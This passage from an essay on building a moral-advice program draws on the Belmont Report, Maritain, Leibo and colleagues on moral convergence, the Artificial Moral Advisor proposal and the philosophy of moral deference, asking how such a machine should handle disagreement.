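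The commission did publish three principles in its Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the report, joined the staff after the commissioners had chosen them. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview with the US Department of Health and Human Services, he recalled asking the staff director what the principles meant. The director wasn't sure, and wasn't sure that the commissioners were either. Beauchamp said the commissioners agreed completely on the three words but still had to work out what they meant and how the principles were related. They thought his draft was too philosophical and had him take out Kant and Mill.

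Toulmin and Jonsen had a theory to promote, and their account fits it well. But Beauchamp later built a well-known approach to medical ethics on similar principles, so his account of how little the commissioners had settled supports Toulmin and Jonsen's quite strongly.

The principles were still useful, because each applied to a different question. According to Beauchamp, respect for persons led to guidelines on informed consent, beneficence to guidelines on weighing risks against benefits, and justice to guidelines on choosing subjects. A committee reviewing an experiment can therefore consider each question separately and reject the experiment if any answer is bad, so it seldom has to rank the principles. Badger's machine often has no such option, because refusing to pull the lever is also a choice.

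The commissioners did face some conflicts, such as over risky research on children who would not benefit from it. They allowed exceptions when a serious public health problem, such as an epidemic, made the research necessary. Jonsen thinks respect for persons clearly came first in the Belmont Report, although the commissioners never stated an order of priority. He also warns that unscrupulous people will look for exceptions that benefit themselves. He and his colleagues wanted a permanent board to interpret the principles, much as the Supreme Court interprets the US Constitution. About 20 years later, he complained that the government was ignoring this recommendation.

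In his own interview with HHS, Jonsen described the principles as secondary to the commission's long reports on particular kinds of research. Most of the recommendations in those reports became federal regulations. The program's builders could likewise collect agreed verdicts, but they would need to reconvene the panel for each new kind of case. If they gave the program only the three principles, somebody would have to interpret them, as Jonsen wanted the board to do.

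### Rights without reasons

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about human rights. In 1947, UNESCO was asking thinkers from many countries what these rights were based on. At one meeting, someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why." The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight countries abstaining, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

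Maritain's story is about philosophers and their colleagues, but government delegates negotiated the Declaration. Diplomats may vote for a text because it is vague or because they do not expect anyone to enforce it. The vote is therefore stronger evidence that governments could accept the wording than that their citizens shared the values.

Unlike a set of verdicts, the Declaration contains general principles. But in *Man and the State* (1951), Maritain pointed out that liberals and communists could write identical lists of rights and still apply them differently, because they would disagree about which value should determine how the rights limit one another. Badger's students had the same trouble with autonomy and suffering. The Declaration also lets governments limit rights by law to protect morality, public order and general welfare, so both a government that bans a newspaper and an editor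 who protests the ban can cite it.

A program that used the Declaration as its constitution could condemn slavery and torture in any country. Such a program would be worth having even if it could not decide how much privacy a politician should lose to a free press.

The builders can test what people agree on by giving them new cases and asking each person to apply the list of principles independently. If nearly everyone reaches the same verdicts, the builders can stop seeking agreement for now, even if people's reasons differ. If people agree only on the cases they have already discussed, they agree on those verdicts and on the wording of the principles, but not on how to apply them. The builders should require more agreement when a mistake would be irreversible, as with euthanasia, than when people could easily correct it.

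Badger's builders may be tempted to stop working toward agreement too soon and choose words that conceal a dispute, because they would have to rely on persuasion. The leaders of a later US commission on medical ethics wanted near-unanimity for the same reason, since the commission could not compel anyone. According to Benjamin, its members avoided a dispute about whether people have a right to health care by saying that society has an obligation to provide access to it. One critic complained that this hid their disagreement about how to share resources fairly.

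### Whether to expect a single ethics

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on people to eventually agree about ethics. They describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence" behind much thinking about AI, which holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually reach the same ethics through discussion. If that were true, the program's builders could treat any remaining disagreement as a reason to keep talking.

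They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. This shows only that people can do without the assumption of convergence, not that it is false. Leibo and colleagues have three better arguments for dropping it:

- Some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.
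- Communities differ in what they count as a good argument. Some want an experiment or a proof, while others look to a sacred text or the wisdom of elders, so a reason that persuades one community may not count as a reason in another.
- People who think they have found the one correct ethics may dismiss everyone who rejects it as irrational, and then coerce them.

In their view, diverse societies stay together because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, not because their members share values. People may obey a ruling they dislike because they think the judge had the authority to make it, because they fear the police, or because they are used to obeying.

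They criticize, among others, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where these improved wishes agree, so his proposal depends on some convergence, but not on people agreeing about everything.

The best reply to Leibo and colleagues is that past disagreement is only indirect evidence about what ideal reasoners would think. Parfit also pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work. He thought it was too early to predict whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, and that high hopes were therefore not irrational.

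Defenders of convergence can also argue that Leibo and colleagues rely on some agreement too. Leibo and colleagues want to replace the search for correct values with the question "How can we live together?", which is useful only to people who want to live together. They accept that peaceful diversity often depends on widely shared procedures and on condemning acts such as war crimes, although they regard these norms as products of history. If different communities can come to condemn war crimes, they might also come to agree on more. A society can also be stable and deeply unjust, as many slave-owning societies with working courts were. Abolitionists thought slave owners were wrong, and this was more than a practical concern about how the two groups could live together.

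Leibo and colleagues also distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible values. But they argue elsewhere that people cannot tell whether a particular moral belief rests on principles other cultures would accept. If so, people often won't know in advance which disputes will last. This is a good reason not to build a machine that works only if everyone agrees, and an equally good reason to keep talking. Simulations in which reflection narrowed the range of views but left more than one are consistent with either position.

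### Building for people who disagree

Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Suppose the couple think he wronged them, he thinks he followed his conscience, and they all consult a machine.

The builders could make one program that abstains when people are divided. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on a policy about blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses. Some members thought these women had the same right to refuse as any other adult Witness, while some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. The committee described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor. This was honest, but it did not help a patient and doctor who disagreed. Abstaining is also not neutral, because if the program gives no answer about the cake, the baker can go on refusing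 and the couple have to go elsewhere.

Leibo and colleagues would let communities shape the rules of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* similarly proposes a variety of AI systems, each trained by its developers on a more coherent version of their own morality. The couple's program could then answer that the baker should serve them, while the baker's could answer that he may refuse. Even if both programs applied their principles perfectly, the couple and the baker would still need somebody else to settle the dispute.

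Leibo and colleagues would leave that to institutions such as courts. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two for a Colorado baker in a case like this one, because state officials had shown hostility towards his religion. The justices did not decide whether a baker could refuse if the officials had treated him fairly, so the ruling gave little guidance for later cases. It is close to the kind of narrow agreement Sunstein recommended.

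Separate programs also raise the question of who belongs to which community. A gay teenager in the baker's congregation might get advice that the congregation's leaders chose, and would need a way to leave or consult another program.

The third design gives each person an adviser that applies their own principles. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that would ask you what you consider right in various situations and work out rules from your answers. It could tell you which restaurant fits your views on animal welfare, or which bin to use if you care about recycling. People who want to be good Catholics or utilitarians but do not know what this requires could choose a version that experts had prepared. Its advice would always mean "if these are your principles, you should do this", so the builders would not have to find out whose principles are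 correct.

The baker's adviser might tell him to decline politely and recommend another bakery, while the couple's might tell them to file a complaint. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share the software with partners and close friends, so that it reminds you to book a restaurant with vegetarian options if your partner is vegetarian. Sharing it would help people who already want to accommodate each other, but the baker and the couple are strangers, and each side may think accommodating the other would be wrong.

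A group of moral experts would add basic filters, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal, to stop a psychopath from using the adviser to pursue cruel aims. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the adviser would then be unreliable in the rare cases in which killing is justified, but Badger's project began with those cases. The adviser could help with shopping but not with the trolley problem or the suffering child. The builders would still have to choose the experts.

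Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism and regard their adviser as a first step away from it. A utilitarian advised to give away half her income might decide to give a third, or reconsider utilitarianism. But nothing in the design would lead the baker and the couple to change their minds in the same direction.

All three designs therefore need a rule for disputes between people who follow different advice, and sometimes that rule can be a compromise. Benjamin describes a British committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that had to recommend a national policy on research using human embryos. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, while others thought its status was much lower and the medical benefits were great. The committee recommended allowing research only in the first 14 days after fertilisation. Its members could support this limit and still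 try to change it later.

A compromise like this is possible because the committee could choose a number of days. The baker might also agree to sell a plain cake that somebody else decorates, but a person at a lever can only pull it or leave it alone. When there is no middle position, people can agree to vote. Benjamin thinks the result then belongs to the whole group, if everyone accepted the vote as the way to decide.

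### Acting on advice you do not understand

With any design, the builders must consider whether anyone should act on an answer without understanding the reasons for it. Philosophers call this moral deference. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend instead of thinking about them, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong.

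Most people would take a doctor's word about a drug, but Eleanor's belief seems to lack something, which Hills thinks is moral understanding. Eleanor cannot explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether the same reasons apply to leather. If she gives up meat, she will not be acting on the reasons that make doing so right.

This is a good reason to want to understand moral advice, but a weaker reason to ignore advice you don't understand. The philosopher David Enoch (2014) argued that when other people will suffer from your mistakes, you should try to reduce the risk of wronging them. If you know a friend is a better judge of wars than you are, relying on your own judgement puts other people at greater risk for the sake of your moral achievement.

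Enoch's argument is convincing if you know that the adviser is more reliable than you are. But Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a moral expert's record only against other moral judgements. We could check Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser on facts, such as which bins the council really recycles, and if its record was good, it would be reasonable to trust it about those. That record would not show that the adviser was right about when to let a patient die.

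What the machine advises also matters. If it advises a doctor against giving a lethal injection, and the patient can comfortably wait a day, the doctor should wait and look for what he may have missed. If it advises him to give the injection, he should refuse until he understands why, because he could never undo a mistake. This policy is less useful when delay is also deadly, as it is for the people on the trolley tracks.

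If most people learned their moral views from the machine, their agreement with it would no longer be evidence that its principles were right. Before each revision, the builders could ask participants to write down their own verdicts and reasons before seeing the machine's. But people who had followed its advice for years might still repeat its answers.
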